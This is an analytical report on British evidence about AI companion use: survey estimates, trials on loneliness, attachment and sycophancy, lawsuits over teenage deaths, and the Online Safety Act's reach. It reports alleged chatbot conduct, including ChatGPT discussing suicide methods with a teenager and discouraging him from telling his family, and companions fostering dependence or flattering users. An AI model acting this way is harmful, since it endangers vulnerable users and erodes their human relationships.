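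For Ofcom's panel of children, the research agency Beano Brain followed 18 children at a time, aged 8 to 17, from March 2025 to February 2026. The children kept an online diary for three days each month. Researchers interviewed 15 or 16 of them every quarter and spoke to a parent in the last part of each interview. Towards the end of that period, the researchers noticed a clear increase in the AI apps the children were using for education and entertainment. More of the parents were using AI as well.

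Ofcom's summary of the panel's findings describes children using tools such as ChatGPT to look things up, and links social connection mainly with group chats and gaming. A 16-year-old whom the researchers call Ruby said group chats with her school friends could lift her mood when she felt lonely or stressed. The panel's findings fit the survey, in which far more children said they used AI for questions and schoolwork than for company.

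The panel is too small to show much about companionship. If 7% of children use chatbots for company, a random group of 18 would include one or two of them on average, and would have about a one in four chance of including none. Beano Brain also deliberately recruited children who were very active online, and Ofcom warns that their experiences may not be typical.

Researchers could still use the panel's method to answer some questions that the survey leaves open. The diary software accepts videos and screen recordings, so a child can show researchers a conversation as well as describe it. An interviewer can also ask what a child means by "someone to talk to", and whether that was on one evening or most nights.

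## What Ofcom's survey of adults found, and why estimates of companion use differ

Ofcom surveyed 2,081 adults in Great Britain and found that 64% had recently used an AI chatbot, compared with 81% of the children in its UK survey. According to bdnews24, 12% of the adults had talked to characters created with AI, and 8% had used chatbots for mental health purposes.

Other UK surveys of companion use give results from under a tenth to four fifths. People's habits are unlikely to vary that much between surveys. The researchers asked different groups different questions and reported the answers as shares of different totals.

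The 64% figure is plausible. Ofcom's annual media survey in autumn 2025 found that 54% of UK adults used AI tools, and Ofcom described adoption as accelerating.

Leaving out Northern Ireland hardly affects the comparison with children. Northern Ireland has less than 3% of the UK's population, so even if no adults there used chatbots, the UK figure would still be about 62%.

### Shares of all adults or of chatbot users

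bdnews24 does not say whether the 12% and 8% are shares of all the adults or only of those who had used a chatbot. Press coverage also gives no fieldwork dates or question wording for the adult survey. The choice of base makes a large difference to the number of people:

- If the 12% covers all 2,081 adults, about 250 of them had talked to an AI character. Great Britain has roughly 54 million adults, so this would represent 6.5 million people.
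- If it covers only the 1,330 or so chatbot users, the number falls to about 160. That is 7.7% of the sample, or 4.1 million people.

The 8% for mental health would be about 166 respondents on the first reading, equivalent to 4.3 million adults, and 107 on the second, equivalent to 2.8 million. Chance matters less than the choice of reading, because with 2,081 respondents the margin of error on 12% is about 1.4 percentage points, a third of the gap between the two readings.

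Ofcom's usual practice suggests that the 12% is a share of chatbot users. It reported children's reasons for using chatbots as shares of chatbot users, and in April 2026 it reported adults' uses of AI as shares of AI users. The Bengali article is slight evidence against this reading, because it puts "of them" before the children's figure for daily use but not before the 12%. But it also gives the figure for role-play among teenagers without saying that the base was recent chatbot users. So the smaller headcount seems a little more likely.

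The 12% has the same weakness as the figure for teenagers' role-play, since it could cover anything from one chat with an imitation Winston Churchill to a three-year relationship with a Replika boyfriend. "Mental health" could include looking up the side effects of an antidepressant as well as confiding in ChatGPT. Some people probably gave both answers, so adding the 12% to the 8% would count them twice.

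### Conversation and companionship

Ofcom had published another 12% figure in April 2026, which is easy to confuse with the one from November. It came from Ofcom's annual media survey of 7,533 UK adults aged 16 and over, conducted through online panels and face-to-face interviews between 29 September and 28 November 2025. Among adults who used AI tools, 12% said they did so "for conversational purposes", including 19% of those aged 25 to 34. Since 54% of adults used AI tools, the 12% is about 6% of all adults.

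Ofcom announced this result under a heading that described people as adopting AI for companionship. In a blog post about the research, *79% of 16-24 year olds in UK use AI tools*, Carrigan objects that Ofcom "unhelpfully" equated conversation with companionship. The objection is a good one, because a person can practise Italian with ChatGPT, or argue with it about football, without wanting its company.

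Ofcom had some evidence for the connection from a separate study in which it interviews about 20 people at home. Some of them treated AI like a person, often without realising it. One participant, whom Carrigan quotes, worked alone at home with only a dog for company and said that imagining another person at the other end made the work less isolating. Another asked ChatGPT how to answer a message from an ex-boyfriend, but would not have valued its advice above a person's.

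These interviews show that conversation can provide company, but we can't tell from them how many of the 12% were looking for company. The figure may also leave some people out. For example, the participant with the ex-boyfriend might have described the exchange as asking for advice and therefore not chosen "conversational purposes" in the survey.

Carrigan worries that the distinction will wear away. He proposes a sequence in which people start with practical tasks, move on to conversation, then to companionship, and end up dependent, and he expects the conditions for each step to grow. This is a hypothesis, and a survey that questions each person only once cannot test it. Ofcom's interview study is better suited because it has followed people since 2005, including more than half of its 20 current participants for at least 15 years. But with so few participants, it could show at most that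 the sequence sometimes happens.

The same objection may apply to Ofcom's statement in November that both children and adults were turning to chatbots for companionship. The evidence for adults may be that 12% had talked to AI characters, which people can do for company, for fun or out of curiosity.

### Four in five young adults

The highest estimate comes from *Me, myself and AI*, a December 2025 report by the Autonomy Institute, a think tank. It found that four in five people in the UK aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion, and that roughly half of those who had were regular users.

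Electronic Specifier, a trade news site, described the survey as nationally representative. The site described AI companions as artificial personas that run on large language models and often have features such as human-like avatars, customisable personalities and long-term memory. The word "often" makes this definition broad. ChatGPT has a memory and lets users adjust its personality, so a student who uses it for essays could reasonably say they use an AI companion.

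Ofcom's media survey suggests that many respondents to the Autonomy Institute's survey counted ordinary assistants as companions. Ofcom found that 79% of people aged 16 to 24 used any AI tool, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. This is almost the same as the share who had interacted with a companion in the Autonomy Institute's survey. Otherwise, the shares would be this close only if nearly every young person who used AI had also tried a companion. The comparison is rough because the age groups and questions differ, but those differences would have to explain a very large gap.

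The Autonomy Institute also found that two in five had used a companion for emotional advice or therapeutic support. This figure is a better guide to companionship because it measures what people did with the chatbot rather than what kind of product they thought it was.

### Trying a companion and using one regularly

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) shows how much the estimate depends on frequency of use. Enock and Margetts, of the Oxford Internet Institute, surveyed 2,002 UK adults online in December 2025. They asked people who had used a chatbot whether they had ever interacted with one "in the form of an AI companion". Their report gives Replika and Character.ai as examples.

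About 20% of the whole sample, or 404 people, said they had used an AI companion. Nearly a third of these users had done so only once or twice. Some 44% of users, or about 178 people, used one at least once a week, which is 9% of the sample. Only 31 people, or 1.5% of the sample, used one daily. A newspaper could truthfully report either that one in five adults has used an AI companion or that one in 65 uses one every day.

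The researchers also asked how often people used chatbots of any kind for five purposes, including "personal and emotional support", such as talking through relationship problems or getting help with important decisions. They reported the answers for people who used chatbots at least weekly, about 68% of the sample. Of these people, 12% used chatbots for support very often, 19% occasionally, 24% very rarely and 45% never.

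Enock and Margetts report a figure of 31%, which combines "very often" and "occasionally". Counting only "very often" would give 12%, or 8% of all the adults surveyed, while counting everyone who had ever done it would give 55%. The same survey question can therefore produce a figure of 8% or 55%, depending on which answers are counted and which group the percentage is based on.

A quarter of weekly users reported having "deep and meaningful conversations". The wording included discussing politics or music, so it would cover ordinary conversations about those subjects. Fewer (14%) reported role-play and chatting with characters, the wording that came closest to describing companion services.

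Estimates of chatbot use for mental health support vary just as widely. Enock and Margetts cite a November 2025 announcement by the charity Mental Health UK that over one in three people were using chatbots for this purpose. Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, reports a survey in England in which nearly 3% of adolescents had used them this way. Use was much higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people, and the research suggested that AI was adding to other sources of help rather than replacing them. Ofcom's figure of 8% of adults lies between the two estimates.

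### Voice assistants

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, used a broader measure in a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, which it published in December 2025. A third of them had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction. Nearly one in ten did so weekly and 4% daily, according to Briefly's *Third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support, research reveals*, a news summary.

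General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT accounted for nearly six in ten of these uses, and voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa came second. A survey limited to companion apps would therefore have missed most of the uses the institute found.

Including voice assistants brings in many people who might never call themselves chatbot users. Most of them presumably ask for the weather or a song, but a person who lives alone may also say good night to the speaker. Whether that counts as AI companionship is partly subjective, and it is getting harder to decide because Amazon has been moving Alexa to a large language model.

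### The results on a common base

The table converts the main results for adults into shares of everyone surveyed, rounded to whole numbers. The conversion of Enock and Margetts's role-play figure leaves out people who used chatbots less than once a week.

| Survey | What counted | Published result | Share of everyone surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, November 2026 | Talked to AI characters | 12%, base unclear | 8% or 12% |
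| Ofcom, April 2026 | Uses AI for conversation | 12% of AI users | 6% |
| AI Security Institute | Ever used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction | A third | 33% |
| AI Security Institute | Does so daily | 4% | 4% |
| Enock and Margetts | Ever used an AI companion | 20% | 20% |
| Enock and Margetts | Uses one at least weekly | 44% of those who had used one | 9% |
| Enock and Margetts | Role-plays at least occasionally | 14% of weekly chatbot users | 10% |
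| Autonomy Institute, ages 18 to 24 | Ever interacted with an AI companion | Four in five | 80% |
| Autonomy Institute, ages 18 to 24 | Regular user | Half of those who had | 40% |

Apart from the results for young adults, the figures for current or repeated use are all 10% or lower, while those for having ever tried something reach 33%. The lower figures agree partly by chance, since they measure different things, such as using AI for conversation and opening Replika every week. Still, their agreement suggests that only a minority of British adults regularly use AI for companionship.

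Enock and Margetts's figures are probably too high for the population as a whole. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. Their sample matched the UK on age, gender and region, but 59% had a degree and 93% had used a chatbot. An Ipsos survey for the BBC, published in February 2026, found that only 58% of people had ever used one. Enock and Margetts warn that the overall rates of use they found are unlikely to represent the UK.

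If chatbot users on Prolific behaved like chatbot users elsewhere, and 64% of adults used chatbots, as in Ofcom's survey, the estimate of weekly companion use would fall from 9% to roughly 6%. That could still be too high, because people who fill in online surveys may be keener than most on talking to chatbots.

### How one person can count in some surveys and not in others

Two invented people illustrate the differences. Leah, 23, uses ChatGPT at work and asks it for advice about her boyfriend roughly twice a month. She also spent one evening on Character.ai in 2024. Gordon, 71, has talked to Alexa every evening since his wife died, but has never used anything he would call a chatbot.

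| Question | Leah | Gordon |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, November 2026: talked to AI characters | Only if 2024 counts | Probably not |
| Ofcom, April 2026: uses AI for conversation | Perhaps not, as she asks for advice | Probably not |
| AI Security Institute: ever used AI for support or company | Yes | Yes |
| AI Security Institute: does so daily | No | Yes |
| Enock and Margetts: ever used an AI companion | Yes | No |
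| Enock and Margetts: uses a companion weekly | No | No |
| Autonomy Institute: ever interacted with an AI companion | Yes | Outside the age range |

Leah counts in two surveys as having used a companion because of one evening two years ago. Gordon probably relies on AI for company far more than she does, but he counts only in the survey that includes voice assistants. In Enock and Margetts's survey, he would say he had never used an AI chatbot and then skip the question about companions.

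### Age and gender

Age explains part of the gap between the Autonomy Institute's results and the others. Among the weekly chatbot users in Enock and Margetts's survey, the odds of using a chatbot for emotional support (the number who do divided by the number who do not) were 26% lower for each additional ten years of age. At that rate, the odds for a 60-year-old would be about 30% of those for a 20-year-old. Older people were also less likely to role-play.

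Men's odds of using chatbots for emotional support were 32% lower than other people's, but their odds of role-playing were 51% higher. A survey that asks about AI characters will therefore find a higher proportion of men among users than one that asks about support. Ofcom's 12% and 8% could differ in the same way and so describe rather different groups of people.

### Surveys of children and teenagers

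Internet Matters (2025) found that 35% of children who use chatbots said it felt like talking to a friend, compared with 50% among vulnerable children. It also found that 23% had sought advice from a chatbot and 12% said they talked to one because they had no one else to speak to. The report's title is easily confused with that of the Autonomy Institute's report.

The 12% is higher than the 9% of child users who gave company or someone to talk to as a reason in Ofcom's later survey. This is odd if the answers are taken literally, because wanting company should be more common than having no one else. But the samples and wording differed, and "no one else" may have meant no one else awake at 11 p.m. to some children and no friends at all to others. The two results therefore don't show that loneliness fell among children who use chatbots.

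In 2025, researchers McStay and Bakir surveyed 1,009 teenagers who already used AI companions, so their results cannot be used to estimate how common companion use is. They asked which platforms the teenagers preferred, how much they trusted those platforms, and what they thought of parental supervision. Bangor University released the data in April 2026 as *UK National Survey on Teen AI Companion User Attitudes* (2026).

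According to the description of the data, most teenagers believe AI systems used for companionship can think or understand, but the finding applies only to teenagers who use companions. Those who have never tried one might be more sceptical. Still, teenagers who use companions are the right people to ask for a company that has to explain to its users what a companion is.

### Whether companion use is growing

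These surveys differ too much to show a trend over time. The Autonomy Institute's estimate of four in five and Enock and Margetts's estimate of one in five both date from December 2025, so a change in use can't plausibly explain the gap.

In July 2026, the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) presented Enock and Margetts's results as evidence of growing use. Use has quite likely grown, since many more people now use chatbots, but a survey carried out only once cannot show an increase. The researchers describe their findings more modestly, as a baseline for measuring later changes.

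Ofcom is well placed to measure growth because it surveys adults' media use every year. It would need to keep the question and the method the same, and preferably ask about company separately from conversation. Ofcom said in April that even its latest comparisons with earlier years are only indicative, because it had changed how it ran the survey.

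## What studies show about effects on users

Experiments on adults have mostly found small effects. Talking to an AI companion relieves loneliness for a while, but weeks of regular use have generally not left people happier or less lonely. Some users still become attached to the chatbot. There appears to be no published randomised trial of companions in under-18s.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

The newest experiment is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026). It randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants, 306 of them for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked for ChatGPT messages sent from other devices.

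Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. The p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

The two-week group also reported more frequent in-person contact (0.18 standard deviations) and more social support (0.10). Their mood and general wellbeing did not improve measurably, and they worked about as long as the others. Two weeks after the experiment, they were still less lonely (0.16) than the one-day group, though only 442 of the 625 answered that survey.

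Only 3.2% of the participants' conversations with ChatGPT dealt with relationships or personal reflection, so companionship can hardly explain the result. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the chatbot had been taking the place of small exchanges between people. Without it, some participants asked relatives for recipes or talked over ideas with colleagues. But when asked how their social lives had changed, 42% of the two-week group described little or no change, about as many as described an improvement.

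The participants knew how long they had to abstain, so those who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks may have expected to see more of their friends and answered accordingly. The two-week group could also earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. This may be why only 14% of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group. The estimate stayed similar when the researchers adjusted for the dropouts. They also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who would have missed it most.

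### Why heavy users are often lonely

A simpler study would have compared heavy users with light ones, but lonely people may be more likely to seek out chatbots. Suppose 100 of 200 adults are lonely, and 40 of the lonely people and 10 of the others talk to a companion every night. Even if the companion has no effect, 80% of the 50 nightly users are lonely, compared with 40% of the other 150 adults. If it cured ten of its users of loneliness, 60% of the nightly users would still be lonely, and the companion would look harmful.

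Random assignment deals with this because chance puts roughly equal numbers of lonely people in each group. But it works only for what the researchers assign, as a trial by Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI illustrates. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), they gave 981 people a chatbot for four weeks. They assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

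Fang and colleagues detected no significant effect of the voice or the type of conversation. Participants who used the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever group they were in. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* describes the heaviest users as lonelier, less sociable and more dependent. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the heaviest users may resemble the 50 nightly users in the example. It would be accurate but misleading to report that a randomised trial had linked heavy ChatGPT use to loneliness.

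All nine groups in the trial used the chatbot, so the lack of difference between them cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

The same problem affects a finding about people who confide in AI companions. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), a blog essay, describes an August 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* by the Stanford researcher Yutong Zhang and others. In the study, the users who confided most in their chatbots had the lowest wellbeing, especially if they had few people to talk to. The essay concludes that confiding in a machine has the opposite effect to confiding in a friend. That could be true, but people in trouble also have more to confide, and those with few friends have fewer people to confide in.

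In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.ai in the United States, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. After accounting for earlier wellbeing and later use, they found that heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later. But heavier early users tended to remain heavier users, and continued heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing. Less time spent with people in person accounted for most of that link. Each of these indirect associations was tiny, at 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations of wellbeing for each standard deviation of use.

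Zhang and colleagues asked about time spent with other people only in the second survey. A man whose closest friends had moved away in the spring might have turned to Character.ai afterwards, and his answers would fit the same pattern. The study also lost 63% of its original participants, mostly because they had left the website used to recruit them.

### Relief from a conversation and from weeks of them

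The best evidence of benefit comes from experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, who also ran the study of farewell messages. The experiments lasted a week at most and are summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Talking to a companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a stranger did. This is a respectable result, because even brief contact with strangers tends to improve people's mood.

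Longer trials have been less favourable. In one trial that the same paper discusses, a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more over time than a highly supportive chatbot did. A single conversation with a stranger may help no more than one with a chatbot, but the stranger may become a friend after several.

In another trial, researchers assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. They found that chatting had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which counts against the idea that companions are inherently addictive. But with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only effects of around 0.4 standard deviations or more, and would probably miss one as small as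 the change that Zhao and colleagues found.

### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

The largest trial on attachment took place in the UK. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot that acts like a friend makes people more attached to it. The team included researchers from the AI Security Institute, whose survey figures on emotional use of AI come from the same 2,028 adults who took part in the trial.

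The researchers varied the chatbot's friendliness with a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to a language model's internal calculations. They made five versions by changing the vector's strength from −1 to +1. The chatbot was cold and formal at the lower end, while at the upper end it joked, expressed interest in the user, and claimed to have feelings and experiences of its own. Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or UK policy.

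The table shows the average difference between the friendlier versions (above zero) and the colder ones (below zero). Ratings range from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference for friendlier versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points, not significant |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
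| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health, including loneliness | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

The friendlier versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session but only four points more by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the same period. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern that researchers have also studied in addiction.

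A moderately friendly version, at +0.5, attracted people most, while the friendliest put them off. When the researchers scored 100 existing models on the same scale, the typical model from 2025 scored about +0.3. Companies may therefore have been moving unintentionally towards the level that creates the most attachment, because people like friendliness in the short comparisons that developers use for training.

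The researchers also looked for participants who came to want the chatbot more over the month while liking it less, and found that 23% did. That figure means little by itself, because there were four possible combinations of rising and falling scores, and random drift would have put about a quarter of participants in each.

The difference between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a friendlier chatbot instead of a colder one, one more person showed this pattern, or about four more in every hundred. Among people who had both a friendlier chatbot and personal conversations, which is closest to how a companion works, it was one more in every 11. These people showed an early sign of dependence rather than a diagnosis, and the trial did not find that their lives had suffered.

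Participants who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the personal group missed out on a benefit rather than suffered direct harm. They compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The policy group had better emotional health than this baseline group, and the personal group had about the same. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long study or the single conversation, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the rest of the trial.

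The model was Llama 3.1 70B, which was far less capable than the leading models even at the time. A more capable companion might hold people's interest for longer or actually help them.

### Signs of dependence outside the laboratory

Outages give researchers a way to study how users react to losing access to their companions, which would be hard to test by experiment. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* examined posts on a Reddit forum for Character.ai users that had about 2.5 million members. The forum normally received about 33 posts an hour, but during one outage on 10 June it received around 1,000 an hour, more than 30 times the average.

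Many people who posted during outages described anxiety, depression or restlessness, which AISI classed as symptoms of withdrawal. Some said they were losing sleep or neglecting responsibilities. Others asked fellow users for support.

The posts show that some people took the loss badly, but the size of the surge is a poor measure of how many did. Even a thousand posts in an hour would come from at most 0.04% of the members. When any popular service fails, annoyed customers complain on forums, and people who felt nothing had little reason to post. Character.ai's users also like drama and role-play, so some of the talk of withdrawal may have been a joke.

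Interviews give a better idea of what dependence feels like. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes users who increasingly turned to companion chatbots for reassurance and advice, and became distressed when their behaviour changed. One participant felt sad about venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". This person may well have been lonely before using the chatbot, but relying on it had become painful too.

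### Flattery and satisfaction with other people

Companions might also affect how people feel about their friends without reducing the time they spend together. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,364 Americans over three weeks. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas every other day with a chatbot, which agreed with one group, stayed neutral with another and challenged the third. A fourth group used no chatbot.

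People who used the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They were less satisfied even though they spent about as much time with other people. By the end, they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives.

In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 people to discuss a problem with a chatbot and then imagine taking it to a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the agreeable chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. This could explain why a child who gets comfort from a chatbot doesn't mention the quarrel to her mother.

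The researchers also found, in a study of 1,099 adults, that one conversation with an agreeable chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict. This counts against part of the worry about the 12-year-old whose chatbot always sympathises with her, although she is a child and has many such conversations.

When 500 people tried all three chatbot styles without labels, 55% chose to continue with the agreeable one. Those who did were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who preferred the challenging one tended to value its objectivity.

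Diyi Yang of Stanford is an author of this study and of both the ChatGPT experiment and the year-long study of Character.ai users. The three studies use different methods and participants, but sharing an author makes them less independent than studies from unconnected groups.

### What month-long trials can miss

None of these trials was large enough to measure a rare catastrophe. If no one comes to serious harm among *n* users in a trial, the highest risk that would still be consistent with that result, at the usual 95% level, is about:

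highest plausible risk = 3 / n

For 2,000 users, this is one in 670. If companions caused a crisis for one in 10,000 users, a trial of 2,000 would have only an 18% chance of including even one case, but a service with ten million users would have about 1,000. Researchers also monitor participants and may step in when someone is in danger, which makes a trial safer than ordinary use.

Another limit is that most of these trials lasted between one and four weeks, while some people have talked to the same character for years. Over years, attachment might fade, as the novelty did in the UK trial, or a person might gradually lose touch with friends. The year-long study of Character.ai users covers more of that time, but it did not randomly assign participants.

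The largest gap in the evidence is about children, given how much of Ofcom's work on companions concerns them. Teenagers are still learning how to make friends and handle rejection, so a companion could do them more harm than it does adults, or more good if it helped a shy child practise. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) lists social skills practice among the hoped-for benefits of companions, and displaced friendships and warped expectations of intimacy among the risks. Studies of adults cannot show whether the benefits or the harms are more common in children.

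An ethics committee would hesitate to assign 13-year-olds to use an AI girlfriend for a month. It might be more willing to approve a version of the ChatGPT experiment in which teenagers who already use companions stop for two weeks with their parents' agreement. Researchers would need to plan for participants who found stopping very hard.

### The lawsuits against Character.ai and OpenAI

The most serious allegations of harm come from families' lawsuits. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.ai over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He was the American teenager whose case Ofcom raised in its letter the following month. Garcia alleged that the company had designed its chatbots to draw children into intense relationships and had failed to protect her son. Character.ai argued, among other things, that the constitutional right to free speech covered its chatbots' output.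 A federal judge declined to accept this at an early stage and let most of the case go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied causing his death, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that Adam had broken the company's terms of use by getting around its safety measures.

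State governments have also sued, including Kentucky, which sued Character.ai, and California, which sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. A defendant normally has about a month to answer such a complaint, so OpenAI may not have fully replied to California's yet.

A complaint establishes only that someone has made an allegation. When deciding whether a case can proceed, a judge usually assumes that the alleged facts are true and considers whether they would break the law. Garcia's early success therefore did not establish that Character.ai caused her son's death. Neither did the settlement, because companies also settle cases they expect to win when fighting them would be expensive.

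The filings can still contain good evidence. A complete chat log shows exactly what the chatbot wrote, which no survey can do, although lawyers quote the worst passages. Internal documents may show what a company knew about a risk. It is much harder to prove whether a particular teenager would have lived without the chatbot. Lawsuits also cannot show how often such deaths occur, because courts hear only the cases that people bring.

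### The case for companions

*AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* cites an analysis of 70 studies in which social isolation, loneliness and living alone were each associated with a 26% to 32% higher likelihood of early death. Doctors can advise lonely patients to join a club, but medicine has little else to offer them. AI companions are inexpensive and available at any hour. Even a small benefit would matter if it reached millions of people whom no other service reaches.

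Some users may benefit greatly. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them (about 3%) said Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without Replika. Many families who blame a chatbot for a death can't know what would have happened otherwise either, which is a reason to take both kinds of account seriously.

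Older people living alone might also benefit. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 such people, in which frequent users of an AI smart speaker were less lonely two months later. In a 12-week study of 50 older people with chronic pain, loneliness fell among those who followed an enhanced routine with a voice assistant. Neither study randomly assigned people to have a device or go without one, and participants in the larger study chose how often to use it.

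There is little randomised evidence for older adults. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combines three trials with 190 participants in total, and some of the trials may have used robots rather than chatbots. The average effect was a large reduction in loneliness, of 0.67 standard deviations. But the 95% range ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so the trials are compatible with either great benefit or serious harm.

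The evidence is stronger for chatbots that deliver a structured treatment, such as exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, treats short-term symptom relief from these products as better established than the benefits of companions. A six-week trial of an AI wellness app also found benefits. These results show that a chatbot can help people, but they are not evidence for companion products such as AI boyfriends. The same review finds that researchers have documented dependence and displaced relationships in some groups but have not measured how often companions cause them in the population.

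In TechRadar's *No wonder people are turning to it*, about China's rules on AI companions, a therapist warns that banning them could make loneliness worse and argues that "being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful".

The therapist's argument depends on what people would do without an AI companion. The participants who gave up ChatGPT had relatives and colleagues to ask instead. Gordon, the widower who talks to Alexa every evening, might otherwise sit in silence. If a trial offered lonely people either an AI companion or regular calls from a volunteer, the calls would probably help more, but many places have no volunteers to make them.

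The posts from the Character.ai outage suggest that some users had come to depend on their characters, which is a reason to stop companies encouraging dependence. They also suggest that these users would suffer if a ban or bankruptcy took the characters away overnight.

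## Which AI companions the Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act gives Ofcom only limited power to stop companies from encouraging users to depend on AI companions. The Act covers a chatbot if users can share content with each other on the service, if the chatbot searches the web, or if it can produce pornography. The Act does not cover a companion app with none of these features, even if users become very attached to it.

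That was the position before Parliament passed further legislation in 2026. Most of the Act's provisions have been enforceable since July 2025, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's guide, *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*.

### The test for a chatbot

Ofcom set out the test in its December 2025 explainer. The Act regulates three kinds of service:

- user-to-user services, on which people can share messages, images, videos or other content with other users
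- search services, which let people search more than one website or database
- services that publish pornographic images, video or audio, including through a chatbot

A chatbot comes under the Act if it is one of these services or part of one. It falls outside only if it meets all three conditions: users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornographic content.

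The Online Safety Act 2023 defines user-to-user services broadly. Under section 3, a service qualifies if one user may encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared there. It doesn't matter whether anyone shares anything, or how small a part of the service the shared content is. A companion app used mainly for private conversations with an AI would therefore qualify if it also had a gallery for users' pictures, even a rarely used one.

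Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services* says that a bot counts as a user when it interacts with user-generated content and the provider of the service does not control it. Ada's maker controls her, so Sam is the only user in their conversation. Without the condition about control, Sam and Ada would be two users exchanging messages, and every companion app might be a user-to-user service.

The Act covers a foreign service if it has a significant number of UK users or if the UK is one of its target markets. A user-to-user or search service also qualifies if people can use it in the UK and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content presents a material risk of significant harm to them. The Act does not define a "significant number", so an American companion app with a few thousand British users would have to decide for itself whether it has enough to qualify, and be ready to defend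 that decision.

### The test applied to four services

The table summarises how the Act applies to four services, assuming each has a link with the UK and no other relevant features. The answer for the erotic chatbot depends on whether it produces anything besides text.

| Service | Status under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one companion without sexual content | Outside | None |
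| App where users publish characters for others | User-to-user service | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content; protect children if they are likely to use the service; handle reports and complaints |
| Assistant that searches the web | Search service | Similar duties, applied to search results |
| Erotic chatbot with images, video or audio | Pornography service | Highly effective age assurance |
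| Erotic chatbot with text only | Outside the pornography rules | None |

Suppose Ada's maker offers only private conversations with her. The company would have no duties to Sam under the Act, even if he talked to her for six hours a day. It would still have none if he were 13 and Ada told him ways to harm himself, although providers of user-to-user services must protect children from such material. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026), another law firm's guide, concludes that many standalone chatbots will fall outside the regime.

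If Sam posted a screenshot of Ada's reply on a social network, the Act would cover the screenshot as user-generated content, but it would still not cover the original message in the app. The company could bring its app under the Act by adding a group chat, and take it out again by removing that feature. Removing the group chat might protect Sam from other users, but it would not change his conversations with Ada.

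Letting users leave comments or star ratings on Ada would probably not bring the app under the Act, which exempts services where users can communicate only by commenting on or reviewing the provider's own content.

#### Characters that users publish

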